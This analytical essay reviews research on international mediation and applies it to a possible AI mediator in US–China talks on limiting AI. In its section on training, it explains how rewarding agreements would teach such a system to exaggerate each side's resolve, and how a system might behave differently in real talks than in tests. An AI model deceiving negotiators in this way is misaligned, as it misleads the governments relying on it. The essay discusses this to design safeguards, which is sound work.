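Bias also seems to affect what an agreement contains. In *Who Brings Which Peace?*, Svensson (2009) argues that neutral mediators who mainly want a war to end will hurry the parties into lower-quality agreements, while biased mediators take more care over guarantees because they have a side to protect. In peace agreements since 1989, biased mediators did better at securing arrangements such as power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and security guarantees from outsiders. These results don't show whether the parties carried out what they signed.

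*International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (Beber, 2012) argues that biased mediation is relatively ineffective and that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute seldom become mediators. If so, we can learn little from actual mediations about how well an unbiased outsider would have done. *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest* (Lee, 2013) examined 294 mediations by states in disputes between other states from 1945 to 1999. Neither a mediator's impartiality nor its stake in the dispute predicted success by itself, but the two added together did.

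These studies measure a mediator's bias through its alliances, trade or past support, but those ties also give the mediator influence. In March 1975, Henry Kissinger failed to get an agreement between Egypt and Israel. As Lee recounts, the United States then refused to sign new arms deals with Israel until September, when the two countries signed the Sinai Interim Agreement. The United States was plainly closer to Israel, and Israel gave way, as Kydd's theory predicts. But Israel did so under pressure from its arms supplier, so whether it believed American statements about Egypt may have mattered little. Kydd concedes that rewards and threats may explain Gelpi's results too.

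A biased AI mediator with no weapons or trade to withhold would lack the influence that usually comes with bias. The case for building such a system to favour one side therefore has to rest on Kydd's argument about credibility, which statistics on alliances and trade do not test separately from influence.

### Making a neutral mediator believable

Crescenzi and colleagues add to Kydd's model a penalty for lying that grows with the size of the lie and the chance of exposure. In Kydd's example, exaggerating the challenger's resolve lowers the risk of conflict by about 17 percentage points. A neutral mediator will therefore stay honest if the penalty it expects is more than about a sixth of the loss it would suffer from a conflict.

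They argue that democracy raises this penalty, because journalists and opposition politicians are more likely to catch a democratic government lying. International organisations help by supplying independent facts. The US government, for example, had cited documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency examined the documents and found that they were not authentic.

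Crescenzi and colleagues tested the theory on claims to territory, rivers and maritime areas in the Western Hemisphere between 1816 and 2001. Third parties intervened and succeeded more often when they were democracies, when the world was more democratic, and when the disputants belonged to more of the same international organisations. This evidence is indirect, since democracies and shared organisations could help negotiations for reasons unrelated to catching lies. These factors strongly affected whether disputants turned to mediation, and the results on success depended partly on that choice.

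The risk of exposure would do little to deter a mediator from lying in talks over secret AI programmes, because reporters and international officials know little about them. Lies that exaggerate an opponent's resolve are also unusually hard to detect. If a mediator warns that the opponent will walk away and the parties then sign, nobody finds out whether the warning was true.

Another solution is for the mediator to commit, before hearing anything, to a publicly known rule for turning what it hears into recommendations. Salamanca studies this in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (2023), where the mediator questions the party with private information and then makes a recommendation to the party that has to decide. Bias can affect which rule the mediator picks, but not whether it follows the rule.

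In this model, the mediator's bias usually makes no difference. If the informed party is very likely to lie, mediation fails whichever side the mediator favours. If lying is unlikely and the two sides' interests are not too far apart, mediation works, and mediators biased either way would choose the same rule. Bias matters when lying is unlikely but the two sides' interests differ sharply. A mediator who favours the informed party then protects it by revealing nothing, so only a mediator who favours the decision-maker helps.

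*Biased Mediation*, another theoretical paper, also finds that biased mediators can be as effective as unbiased ones once both parties accept them. The favoured side receives a larger share, and in return the other side gets a better chance of a peaceful settlement. Parties that are very uncertain about each other accept such a mediator as long as the bias is not too great.

Kydd assumes that a mediator can always change its story, while Salamanca assumes that it cannot. Salamanca's assumption describes Haig poorly, since he could tell Galtieri whatever he liked. It might fit software better, because two governments could in principle inspect a program's rules before the talks and freeze them.

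### What training would reward

An AI mediator's incentives would come largely from its training. Developers often train a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Suppose they have an AI mediator practise on simulated disputes and score it by how many end in agreement. If the simulated negotiators believe it, exaggerating each side's resolve will raise its score, and training will make it exaggerate more. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the mediator favours neither country. Governments that knew how the developers had scored it would have good reason to discount its warnings, including the true ones.

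Developers could instead score the system on accuracy. It might state the probability that the challenger is reluctant and lose points equal to the square of its error. If its estimate is 0.6, its expected loss is 0.24 points if it reports 0.6 and 0.28 if it reports 0.4. It therefore scores best by reporting its actual estimate, regardless of the effect on the talks. Kydd makes a similar point about a stranger who is asked the time and has no reason to give the wrong answer.

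Such a system would differ from Kydd's neutral mediator because failed talks would not harm it. This makes it believable, but also means it would sometimes give advice that makes conflict more likely. In the example, an accurate report that the challenger was probably reluctant raised the risk of conflict from 12.5% to 20%. Economists have long modelled mediators that follow fixed rules and sometimes allow conflicts they could have prevented. Kydd objects that such a mediator is an "automaton" and that a real diplomat who wanted peace would break the rules. This objection is weaker when the mediator is a machine, although the governments using it would have to resist overriding it.

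Accuracy is also harder to score than agreement. Developers can see whether a deal was signed, but they may never learn how willing a state really was to fight. They would need to train the system on invented disputes in which they had set each side's willingness to fight, and a system that was accurate in those disputes might be less accurate about Beijing or Washington.

A developer could still give the system some credit for agreements if it also penalised exploitation, as the model in *The Honest Broker* does. For example, if the system gained 1 point for a deal that both sides keep, got nothing for no deal, and lost 3 points for a deal that one side breaks at the other's expense, it would recommend a deal only if it estimated the chance of both sides keeping it at above 75%. Without the penalty, it would recommend the same deal even at a 10% chance.

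This helps only if both governments can confirm it. A developer could say that it rewarded only accuracy even if that were false. Each government would need to see how the scoring worked, know that no later training had changed the result, and check that the system used in the talks was the one it had inspected, with no hidden instructions. Each could also run its own copy on invented disputes and look for exaggeration. Such tests would catch a crude bias fairly easily, but they might miss a system that behaved differently in real negotiations.

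### One mediator for each side

If no single system can satisfy both Washington and Beijing, each government could have a mediator that favours it and advises it about the other's resolve. Each mediator would then be in the position that Kydd attributes to Chernomyrdin. The arrangement could also help with fears of cheating, because in *The Honest Broker* a mediator that favours one side can still be honest with that side about the other. AI models already show some national leanings, so developers might not have to create them.

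The evidence from civil wars is encouraging. Nearly half of the mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator, and Menninga finds that agreement was more likely when the mediators included friends of both the government and the rebels, though only in small teams. *Leanings and Dealings*, which covers civil-war mediation by international organisations from 1975 to 2004, similarly reports that organisations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members had stayed out of the conflict. But the mediators in these studies were states and organisations that could also protect their friends or put pressure on them.

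Two AI systems could offer only information. If the American-leaning one relied on American intelligence, it would be just another adviser to Washington. If it relied on Beijing's statements, it would face the same bluffing as any other mediator.

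## What can a mediator do with secrets that the parties cannot?

A government may tell a mediator in confidence what it would never tell its rival, and the mediator can choose how much to pass on. Whether this helps depends on the kind of secret, and rivals over AI have secrets about both their resolve and their strength. If the two sides are hiding their resolve, a mediator who knows only what they say can achieve no more than they could by talking directly. If they are hiding their strength, the same mediator can prevent some conflicts, provided that it keeps confidences and sometimes gives up a deal it could have made.

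### Secrets about resolve

Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a wide range of negotiations, two sides who talk directly can reach any outcome they could reach through a mediator. They assume that each side is unsure of the other's costs or resolve, and that either can choose war over any settlement. They also assume that the mediator learns only what the two sides tell it and cannot reward them, punish them or change who may propose what. Under these conditions, it makes no difference whom the mediator favours or how many private meetings it holds.

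To help, a mediator has to learn the secret and then get the other side to believe it. A state that would be badly hurt by war gains by seeming tough, so it will lie to a mediator who would report an admission truthfully, and that mediator learns nothing. If the mediator cares only about peace and calls every opponent tough, the state can safely admit this, but the other side will ignore whatever the mediator says.

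The biased mediator that Kydd recommends has this problem too. Its bias makes it believable only because it has evidence from a source other than the challenger. If the challenger were its only source, every challenger would claim to be resolute.

A mediator might, for example, draw lots to decide how much to reveal. Fey and Ramsay's proof shows how the parties could do this themselves. Each government announces its costs and picks a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the decimal part of the sum, so 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.2. As long as one government picks at random, the result is random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. They then look up what a mediator would have recommended for those costs and that draw, and follow that recommendation.

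To stop either government from departing from this procedure, Fey and Ramsay suppose that both would then reject the settlement and go to war, even if both preferred the settlement. That is logically consistent, because a government that expects the other to reject a deal loses nothing by rejecting it too, but it is hard to imagine real governments behaving this way. The theorem establishes what direct talks could achieve in principle, but a mediator may still make the same result easier to reach.

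A mediator can also make talks possible. Fey and Ramsay mention the United States and Iran, which have no embassies in each other's capitals. They also mention the Oslo talks of the 1990s, when Norway gave cover to an Israeli government that faced strong opposition at home to negotiating with the Palestinians. The United States and China already talk openly, so they need this help less.

### Mediators who know something

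Fey and Ramsay tested the theorem by reanalysing Dixon's disputes. They separated go-betweens from arbitration and from "conciliation", in which an outsider brings about negotiations. They counted only go-betweens who acted before any outsider had investigated the facts, because these were less likely to have information of their own. They also measured success by whether the dispute ended, whereas Dixon had accepted partial settlements.

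In a comparison of different phases of the same dispute, arbitration and conciliation roughly doubled the odds that the dispute would end. Go-betweens raised the odds by about half, but this estimate was not statistically significant.

These results support the theorem only weakly. The estimate for go-betweens is so imprecise that the true effect could range from a 40% cut in the odds to more than a tripling, which includes the estimated effect of arbitration and conciliation. The student experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues is also ambiguous. Its facilitators could not see either player's payoffs, so under the theorem they should have made no difference, yet they made agreement more frequent without improving the players' results.

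There is better evidence that knowledgeable mediators do well. Savun predicted about a 40% chance of success for mediators with the most independent information, meaning information that didn't come from the disputants, and about 1% for those with none. But Savun inferred this knowledge from embassies, trade and alliances, which also give a mediator influence.

Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels (2020), in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, argue that combatants find it harder to mislead experienced diplomats who know the country, the fighters and local civil society. Using peace agreements from 1989 to 2005, they found strong support for the idea that such knowledge helps. But a diplomat who has spent years in Beijing may understand its leaders well without knowing what its AI laboratories have built.

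Fey and Ramsay's main example of an informed mediator is Robert Gates, then the US deputy national security adviser, who visited India and Pakistan during their crisis in 1990. Gates used American intelligence and war games to convince each government that it would gain nothing from a war. Neither side had to reveal anything to Gates, because the information was about how a war would go, which an outsider could study independently. But we can't tell from this one case how much the information mattered, because Gates also represented a superpower that both governments had reason to please.

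Fey and Ramsay count information as independent only if the disputants cannot get it themselves, which rules out news reports and the internet. An AI mediator trained on public text has no independent information by that standard. It might analyse the likely course of an AI race very well, but the United States and China could run the same analysis with their own AI systems. To do what Gates did, the mediator would need access to information that at least one of them cannot get.

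### Secrets about strength

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) also gives its mediator no independent information, but here the secret is each side's strength. In an example using the paper's formulas, two states dispute a prize worth 1, and war would leave only 0.8 of it. A strong state would win 80% of what remains against a weak one, so it expects 0.64 and its opponent expects 0.16. Two equally matched states would expect 0.4 each. Each state has an even chance of being strong and knows only its own strength.

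Splitting the prize equally would avoid every war if both states always agreed to it. But a strong state that knows nothing about its opponent expects 0.52 from fighting, the average of 0.64 and 0.4, so it refuses half the prize.

Suppose the two states tell each other how strong they are. Two weak states split the prize equally. A strong state facing a weak one insists on 0.64 of the prize, which it could get by fighting, and leaves 0.36. An honest weak state therefore gets 0.5 or 0.36, depending on its opponent, and 0.43 on average.

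A weak state that bluffs gets 0.64 from a weak opponent, so bluffing is worthwhile unless it brings an average of 0.22 or less against a strong one. To deter bluffing, talks between two states that both claim to be strong must therefore fail often. A bluffer gets 0.5 if these talks succeed and 0.16 if they end in war, so they can succeed at most 3 times in 17, or about 18% of the time. Both states are strong in a quarter of all disputes, and at least 14 in 17 of those, or about 20.6% of all disputes, end in war.

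A mediator who hears each state in private can do better. When one state is strong and the other weak, the mediator sometimes proposes an equal split. The strong state cannot tell from this proposal whether its opponent is weak or also strong. Compared with war, it gains 0.1 by accepting if the opponent is strong and loses 0.14 if the opponent is weak. It will accept as long as the mediator doesn't make the proposal too often to unequal pairs.

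The occasional equal split gives a weak state more reason to be honest, because it then does better against a strong state if it is honest and worse against another weak state if it bluffs. The mediator can therefore discourage bluffing with fewer walkouts. Let *x* be the chance that the mediator proposes a settlement to two strong states, and *y* the chance that it proposes an equal split to an unequal pair.

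- An honest weak state gets 0.5 against a weak opponent and 0.36 + 0.14*y* against a strong one.
- A bluffer gets 0.64 − 0.14*y* against a weak opponent and 0.16 + 0.34*x* against a strong one.
- Honesty is at least as good as bluffing if 0.06 + 0.28*y* ≥ 0.34*x*.
- A strong state accepts an equal split if 0.14*y* ≤ 0.1*x*, so *y* can be at most 5*x*/7.

With *y* at this maximum, the condition for honesty becomes 0.06 ≥ 0.14*x*, so *x* can be as high as 3/7, or about 43%. The mediator walks out on the other 4/7 of disputes between strong states, and war occurs in 14.3% of all disputes. Setting *y* to zero gives the result for direct talks again.

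| Pair of states | Share of disputes | Best truthful direct exchange | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 25% | Equal split | Equal split |
| One strong, one weak | 50% | 0.64 to the strong state | 0.64 to the strong state (69%) or equal split (31%) |
| Both strong | 25% | Equal split (18%) or war (82%) | Equal split (43%) or war (57%) |
| War in all disputes | | 20.6% | 14.3% |

Hörner and colleagues prove that an arbitrator could do no better than the mediator anywhere in their model. An arbitrator could order a strong state to accept about 0.6 from a weak one, which the strong state would refuse if it had the choice. But the mediator's mixture of 0.64 and 0.5 has the same average, so it gives both states the same incentives. Like the mediator, the arbitrator has to let some disputes end in war, because otherwise every weak state would claim to be strong.

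With these payoffs, a mediator does better than direct talks only if each state's chance of being strong is between about 41% and 58%. Above that range, strong states are cautious enough to accept half without help. Below it, bluffing is so tempting that the mediator must walk out on every pair that claims to be strong, which leaves no genuine equal splits among which to hide the others. The mediator helps in a wider range of cases if war is very destructive. The comparison is with brief direct talks. Longer exchanges might do better in theory, although the mediator kept its advantage when Hörner and colleagues tried some richer forms of direct communication.

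### Why the kind of secret matters

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) attributes the difference between the two results to what the mediator conceals. A state that does not know its opponent's strength does not know how well it would do in a war, so a mediator that conceals the opponent's weakness can make it more cautious. But in Fey and Ramsay's example, the first state expects *p* − 0.1 from war whatever the war would cost its opponent, so concealing the opponent's costs does not make it any more afraid of fighting.

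In a contest over AI, capability resembles strength, because a secret advance at an American laboratory raises America's chance of coming out ahead and lowers China's. Willingness to race is closer to resolve, because it depends on how much spending, public anger and risk of accidents a government will tolerate. An AI mediator without independent information could therefore do more about hidden capabilities than about hidden willingness. Each government might tell the mediator in confidence how far its unreleased models surpass its public ones, and the mediator would then propose equal caps on computing power or caps that favoured the stronger side.

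Real secrets are harder to separate into types. If China is short of chips, it is less likely to win a race and would also suffer more from running one. The model also gives both states the same chance of being strong, whereas Bessent believes that China's chipmakers are far behind. A government that is confident of its rival's weakness has little reason to accept an equal split, and a mediator will not change its mind by withholding information about that rival.

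The theorem about resolve is also less of an obstacle if bargaining takes time. *Mediation in reputational bargaining* (Fanning 2019) models two parties who lose by delay and who each suspect that the other may never lower its demand. John Dunlop, a mediator and former US labor secretary, described a common technique for such cases. The mediator proposes a package to each side privately and announces a deal only if both accept.

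Fanning shows that this technique fails in the model if the mediator applies it perfectly. A party that accepts the package and then hears nothing will conclude that the other side refused and is probably immovable, so it becomes more willing to give in. A flexible opponent can foresee this, so it turns down the compromise in the hope of getting everything. The mediator can fix this by sometimes withholding a deal that both sides have accepted, which makes silence weaker evidence that the other side refused. With this change, an uninformed mediator can help, at least if both parties are likely to be flexible.

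Talks on AI may resemble Fanning's model more than a single final offer before a war, since both governments can keep negotiating while the race goes on. But in Fanning's model, an arbitrator, who can impose terms, does far better than a mediator, whereas Hörner and colleagues found that the two do equally well.

### Can software keep a promise to walk away?

When two states both claim to be strong, the mediator in the example knows that each expects 0.4 from fighting and would accept 0.5, but it must still walk out 57% of the time. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who cannot commit to walking out may be no more effective than direct talks. Kydd doubts that any diplomat who wanted peace would keep that commitment.

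Hörner and colleagues reply that real mediators do quit. In 38 of 91 failed attempts in the Issue Correlates of War data, the mediator did not try again with the same two parties for at least ten years. They admit that this evidence is not conclusive, and a mediator may stay away because nobody invites it back.

They also describe Kofi Annan's mediation in Kenya after the disputed election of December 2007. Annan told the parties he would not stay forever, and suspended the talks when they stalled. The parties then negotiated with more urgency. But Annan was reacting to their behaviour, while the mediator in the model decides by lottery whether to walk out. If its rule works, no weak state bluffs, so it abandons only strong states that told the truth, which a human mediator would find much harder to do.

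A program could do it easily, once the two governments had inspected its rule and frozen the code. The lottery could use the method in Fey and Ramsay's proof, with each government submitting a secret number, so that neither government nor the developer could rig the result. The program would also have to keep the draw secret, because a strong state that knew the draw could sometimes work out whether its opponent was weak. This secrecy makes the program hard to audit. If the program quit, a government could not check that it had followed the rule in that case without learning what it was supposed to hide.

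In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested a program of this kind. Pairs of participants, mostly students, bargained over a resource. If they failed to agree, the resource shrank to 70% of its value, and a strong player matched with a weak one took everything that was left. In some rounds, the participants sent messages directly to each other. In others, each sent a confidential message to a computer that applied the best rule from Hörner and colleagues' theory. A screen in the laboratory displayed the rule throughout.

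When players had an even chance of being strong, weak ones admitted their weakness in 57% of messages to the computer and 31% of messages to each other. When the chance was one in three, the figures were 64% and 30%. But players reached peaceful agreements no more often through the computer than by talking directly.

One reason is that the rule depends on near-perfect honesty. In the worked example, a strong state offered an equal split expects to do equally well by accepting or fighting. If one weak state in ten bluffed, the strong state would expect slightly more than half from fighting. If strong states then refused every equal split, war would occur in about 44% of disputes, far more than with direct talks. Players in the experiment refused less often than this logic implies, but often enough to cancel the benefit of greater honesty.

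A more cautious rule would give up some of the theoretical gain. If the mediator in the example halved *y* relative to *x*, strong states would clearly prefer to accept, and war would occur in 18.8% of disputes, which is only slightly better than 20.6%.

The experiment also included rounds in which a participant acted as mediator without a fixed rule. Weak players were honest with these human mediators in 38% or 49% of messages, depending on the chance of being strong. That was more often than with each other but less often than with the computer, which suggests that people confide more in a mediator bound by a known rule. But the human mediators were untrained and had announced no rule, so the result does not show that people would be more honest with software than with a professional who had announced one.

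Even a program that never breaks its rule cannot stop the governments from talking again after it quits. In the example, it quits only when both states have claimed to be strong, so each state learns what the other claimed. If both were honest, they now know that an equal split is better than war, and either could reopen talks. A weak state that expected this would have less to fear from bluffing. In the theory, war follows only because Hörner and colleagues treat the program's quitting as an implicit suggestion to fight, which each state follows because it expects the other to do so.

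Meirowitz and colleagues argue that a small chance of renewed talks does no harm, because the mediator can make up for it by quitting more often. But in the example, two states that claim to be strong must go to war 57% of the time. If renewed talks would rescue more than 43% of failed negotiations, the mediator could not reach that rate even by quitting every time.

Meirowitz and colleagues think renewed talks are unlikely, partly because leaders who have threatened war suffer politically if they back down. In a dispute over AI, the chance of renewed talks would probably be high, because Washington and Beijing already have a standing dialogue. The governments could also start a second copy of the AI mediator with a more forgiving rule. In Kenya, Annan first obtained assurances that other countries would not offer rival mediation, even though a mediator like him is much harder to find than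 a program is to copy.

Software can ensure that the mediator keeps its commitment to walk out, but it doesn't bind the two governments. They could agree not to negotiate for a year after a walkout, but both would want to break that promise as soon as the program quit.

### Does the prospect of mediation encourage arming?

States that expect someone to settle their disputes peacefully may be more willing to arm heavily beforehand. Meirowitz and colleagues study this by adding an earlier stage to the model, in which each state secretly decides whether to pay to become strong. The payoffs from the worked example, with an arming cost of 0.09, show how this works.

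Suppose first that the states make demands without communicating. An armed state demands 0.64 and an unarmed one 0.36, so they fight only if both are armed. Arming gains a state 0.14 against an unarmed opponent, because it gets 0.64 instead of 0.5. Against an armed opponent it gains only 0.04, because it gets 0.4 from war instead of 0.36 from peace. When half of all states arm, these gains average 0.09, which just covers the cost of arming.

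Suppose direct talks let two armed states settle one time in ten. Arming becomes slightly more rewarding, so more states arm. Talks prevent some wars between armed states, but there are more pairs of armed states, so war becomes more common overall.

A mediator, by contrast, leads fewer states to arm because it shrinks the advantage of being strong. Its occasional equal splits help a weak state that faces a strong one, while a strong state gets no more on average than it would from fighting.

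| | Share of states that arm | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 50% | 25% |
| Direct talks | 56% | 28% |
| Mediator | 44% | 17% |

(The chance of war with a mediator is higher here than the 14.3% in the earlier example, even though fewer states are strong. Weak opponents are more common, so bluffing is more tempting and the mediator has to walk out more often.)

Meirowitz and colleagues prove that the pattern holds generally for intermediate arming costs (about 0.082 to 0.099 in this example). They also show that a mediator who cares only about the dispute at hand discourages arming just as effectively as one whose instructions also cover arming, as long as neither can offer bribes. To stop weak states from pretending to be strong, the mediator has to keep the rewards of strength low, which also gives states less reason to become strong.

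The AI equivalent of arming would be stockpiling chips or expanding a secret programme before negotiations. The model implies that a bilateral dialogue like the one between Washington and Beijing could encourage such a build-up if both sides expected the dialogue to defuse confrontations. The effect is probably weaker than in the model, because AI has commercial value and governments would build much of the same capacity without any dispute. They also cannot hide all of it, whereas the model assumes that arming is secret.

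The promised benefit of mediation is even less certain. In a laboratory experiment by Casella and colleagues, concealing an opponent's strength failed to produce more peace, and they point out that Meirowitz and colleagues' result relies on the same concealment.

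## Do mediated agreements last?

Two governments that agree to limit AI training need the agreement to hold for years, possibly after the mediator has left. *Agreement without peace* (Beardsley, 2008) tested the early and late effects of mediation on international crises from 1918 to 2001. Mediators helped the parties find terms that both could accept, but the resulting agreements were less durable than ones the parties would have reached alone.

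Beardsley extended this work in a 2011 book, *The Mediation Dilemma*, which estimates that the benefits of mediation last about four and a half years. Signing an agreement by itself made little difference to whether a crisis recurred. In the full record since 1918, nearly half of the crises ended in some sort of agreement, and 52% of those recurred, compared with 50% of the rest. Mediation made a larger difference, with 34% of mediated conflicts relapsing over ten years, compared with 21% of unmediated ones.

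Studies of this kind estimate the risk that a conflict will restart in a given month if it has not restarted already. The usual statistical model assumes that mediation multiplies this risk by the same amount in every month. Beardsley's model let the multiplier change over time, so it could show mediation lowering the risk at first and raising it later.

Suppose an unmediated agreement has a 6% chance of collapsing each year, while a mediated one has a 3% chance in each of the first four years and a 10% chance in each year after that. After four years, 89% of the mediated agreements and 78% of the unmediated ones survive. After ten years, 47% of the mediated agreements and 54% of the unmediated ones survive. Mediation would therefore look helpful in a four-year study and harmful in a ten-year one. Beardsley thinks this difference between short-term and long-term effects explains why earlier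 studies contradicted each other.

### Why mediated bargains might come apart

A mediator with money or weapons to offer can get a state to accept terms that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and one of them would win a war with probability 0.4 and lose 0.1 by fighting. That state expects 0.3 from war, so it should reject a share of 0.25. If a mediator adds aid worth 0.1, it will sign. When the aid stops, it has a reason to fight, because its 0.25 is less than the 0.3 it expects from war. Agreements secured by threats fail in the same way once nobody expects the mediator to carry them out.

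Camp David lasted because the United States kept up its pressure. President Carter threatened to criticise the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, before Congress, and increased the number of aircraft the United States would sell to Egypt and Saudi Arabia, according to The National's review of Kyle Beardsley's 2011 book. Afterwards the United States gave generous aid to both Egypt and Israel, and it cared enough about Israel's security to maintain the pressure.

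Mediation may also stop the parties from learning how strong they are. Both sides learn something from each battle about what they would gain by fighting on. If an outsider halts the war early, each may still believe it was about to win. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail when third parties had pressured the two sides into them. Ceasefires lasted longer when one side had consistently won the battles, presumably because both sides could see what terms the fighting justified.

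In an AI race, governments learn about their relative strength from model releases and chip production rather than from battles. They would keep learning during talks, but a limit on training would prevent them from finding out who would have built the more capable system. Five years into such a limit, each government might believe that it had given up a race it was winning.

Even well-chosen terms can become unacceptable to one side when power shifts. If the state's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6, it expects 0.5 from war and will no longer settle for a share of 0.4. Such a shift could break any agreement, but a smaller one is enough if a mediator has pushed one side close to the least it would accept. A state with a share of 0.4 has no reason to fight until its chance of winning passes 0.5, whereas a state that a mediator has talked down to 0.31 has a reason once its chance passes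 0.41.

Demands can change for domestic reasons too. Sierra Leone's government signed a peace agreement with rebels in November 1996, but its army opposed the terms and staged a coup the following May.

### Do mediators simply get the fragile cases?

In *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, Gartner and Bercovitch (2006) offer a rival explanation for the short lives of mediated agreements. They argue that mediators get the tough disputes, whose settlements would be fragile whoever arranged them. Mediation itself, in their view, helps settlements last by dealing with some of the issues behind the conflict, but not enough to offset the difficulty of the cases. They analysed more than 1,400 settlements with several statistical methods, including one designed to correct for selection, and found support for both effects.

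Mediation could produce a risk of failure that starts low and rises later without harming any agreement, so that pattern doesn't necessarily favour Beardsley. In the invented example below, the mediated and unmediated groups each begin with 60 solid agreements, which never fail, and 40 fragile ones. Mediators prevent many failures in the first four years but have no effect after that, and half of the remaining fragile agreements in each group then fail.

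| | Unmediated | Mediated |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Failures in the first four years | 30 | 10 |
| Agreements still standing | 70, of which 10 are fragile | 90, of which 30 are fragile |
| Later failures | 5 of 70 (7%) | 15 of 90 (17%) |
| Total failures | 35 | 25 |

In this example, the later failure rate is more than twice as high with mediation only because mediators kept fragile agreements alive long enough to fail late. Delaying failures cannot raise the overall failure rate, yet Beardsley's relapse figures are higher with mediation (34%) than without it (21%). Either mediation did some harm or the mediated conflicts were harder from the start, as Gartner and Bercovitch believe. We can't tell which from the raw percentages.

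The two sides also disagree about civil wars. Gartner and Bercovitch found that mediated agreements were more likely to be short-lived unless they involved nonstate actors, such as rebel groups. According to The National, Beardsley argues in his book that mediation works even worse within a country than between countries, because the enemies have to keep living under one government. This disagreement hardly matters for the United States and China, since on both accounts mediated agreements between states are likely to be less durable than unmediated ones.

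Later work suggests that the type of pressure matters. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2019) compared similar ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 with and without outside pressure. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefire breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Pechenkina argues that all pressure leaves at least one side unhappy with the terms, but crippling pressure makes another war so damaging that the unhappy side tries to renegotiate instead. Gartner, in *The influence of directive strategies on settlement duration*, likewise argues that forceful mediation helps agreements last and looks ineffective only because mediators use it in hard cases.

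Outsiders could apply little more than diplomatic pressure to Washington or Beijing, and that has the worst record in Pechenkina's data.

### Terms that go with longer peace

Some agreements may last because of their terms. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper*, studied 48 ceasefires in interstate wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. Peace lasted longer when the agreement created a demilitarised zone, a third party explicitly guaranteed it, monitors or peacekeepers arrived, or the parties set up a joint commission to handle disputes. The more of these measures an agreement contained, the longer it tended to hold.

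Fortna attributes this to the terms' ability to make an attack less worthwhile, reduce uncertainty about what each side is doing, and keep accidents from restarting the war. Precise wording helps reduce uncertainty because nobody can identify a violation unless the agreement defines compliance.

Kane's (2019) review of the statistical research, *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace*, reports that Fortna found no evidence that arms control provisions made ceasefires last. This is discouraging for AI agreements, because a limit on AI training is essentially an arms control provision. But the arms control provisions in her ceasefires were additions to deals about ending a war, and 48 cases may be too few to reveal a modest effect.

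Kane's review mostly concerns civil wars, where peace agreements often fail. In a study of 216 agreements signed between 1975 and 2011, only 58% stopped the violence for at least five years. Peace again tended to last longer when outsiders guaranteed it. In a 1997 study of 41 civil wars, Barbara Walter ranked these guarantees by strength, from a public promise to at least 500 troops to at least 10,000, and found that stronger ones worked better.

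Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun's study of 51 civil-war settlements, which Kane also reviews, is more relevant to AI agreements. They found that war was less likely to resume when the settlement reduced uncertainty, particularly when each side reported its military capabilities and a third party had a mandate to check the reports. Governments could declare their chips and large training runs in the same way.

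One objection to all these results is that parties who already intend to keep the peace are the ones willing to accept inspectors and detailed rules. Fortna rejects the extreme version, that agreements have no effect of their own. But if the objection is even partly right, adding the same clauses to a deal between less willing governments would achieve less than the statistics imply. The clauses would still have some use as a signal, because a government that accepts burdensome checks shows its rival that it probably means to comply. Kane advises mediators to treat refusals as signals of intent too. A refusal would be harder to interpret in talks over AI, because even a sincere government has commercial and military secrets to protect.

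### Mediators who stay

In *Finding a Peace that Lasts*, Reid (2017) distinguishes two kinds of mediator leverage. Capability leverage comes from wealth and power, and credibility leverage comes from historical and cultural ties that help the mediator understand the conflict better. In civil war mediation attempts between 1989 and 2006, capability leverage made short-term success more likely, while credibility leverage produced more durable peace. Agreements lasted more than twice as long when the mediator had credibility leverage, according to Peace Science Digest's *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements*.

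This favours softer mediation, the only kind an AI mediator without a backer could offer. But it supports AI mediators less than it seems to, because an AI system might know a lot about a dispute while having no history with either side. Mediators with old ties to a country may also do well because they stay involved in its affairs after the signing.

In *Once and Future Peacemakers*, Chen and Beardsley (2020) give two reasons why such continuity should help. A third party that managed the conflict during the fighting knows the parties and has a reputation with them. By staying, it also signals that it will keep monitoring and enforcing the deal, which makes each side more confident in the deal. In African civil wars, they found that third parties were more likely to take part afterwards if they had been involved during the fighting, were neighbouring countries, or otherwise had a stake in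 the outcome.

Many mediators leave once they have a deal, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *It ain't over 'til it's over* notes that they are often criticised for leaving others to carry it out. In Rwanda, regional states, Western governments and international organisations took part in the talks that led to the Arusha Accords of 1993, but many of them did not want to guarantee the terms and left that job to a weak UN force. Chen and Beardsley say the genocide of April 1994 resulted directly from the missing guarantee. That is a strong claim about an event with several causes, but the accords did lack a guarantor with real power.

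The evidence from peacekeeping is better, because researchers can compare places where outsiders stayed with places where they did not. Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace*, tried to control for how difficult each case was and found that peacekeepers made an important contribution to stability after civil wars.

An AI mediator could stay indefinitely and keep a complete record of what the negotiators meant by each clause. This would serve Chen and Beardsley's first purpose but do little for the second. Peacekeepers signal commitment because their governments pay for them and put them at risk, whereas running a program costs almost nothing. The signal would have to come from a government or international organisation that had something to lose if the agreement failed.

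### Talking to gain time

Some parties enter negotiations without wanting an agreement. Danneman (2013) points out in *Committing to Bargain* that disputants can use talks to build up their forces, especially during a ceasefire. An opponent who suspects this has good reason to refuse to talk.

Beardsley found that mediation tends to occur when disputes are manageable or when the parties have reasons to accept it that are described in the 2006 study as "devious". Mediation worked best when neither side had an incentive to stall. But this evidence is indirect, because researchers can't observe a government's intentions and have to infer them from circumstances in which delay would have been useful.

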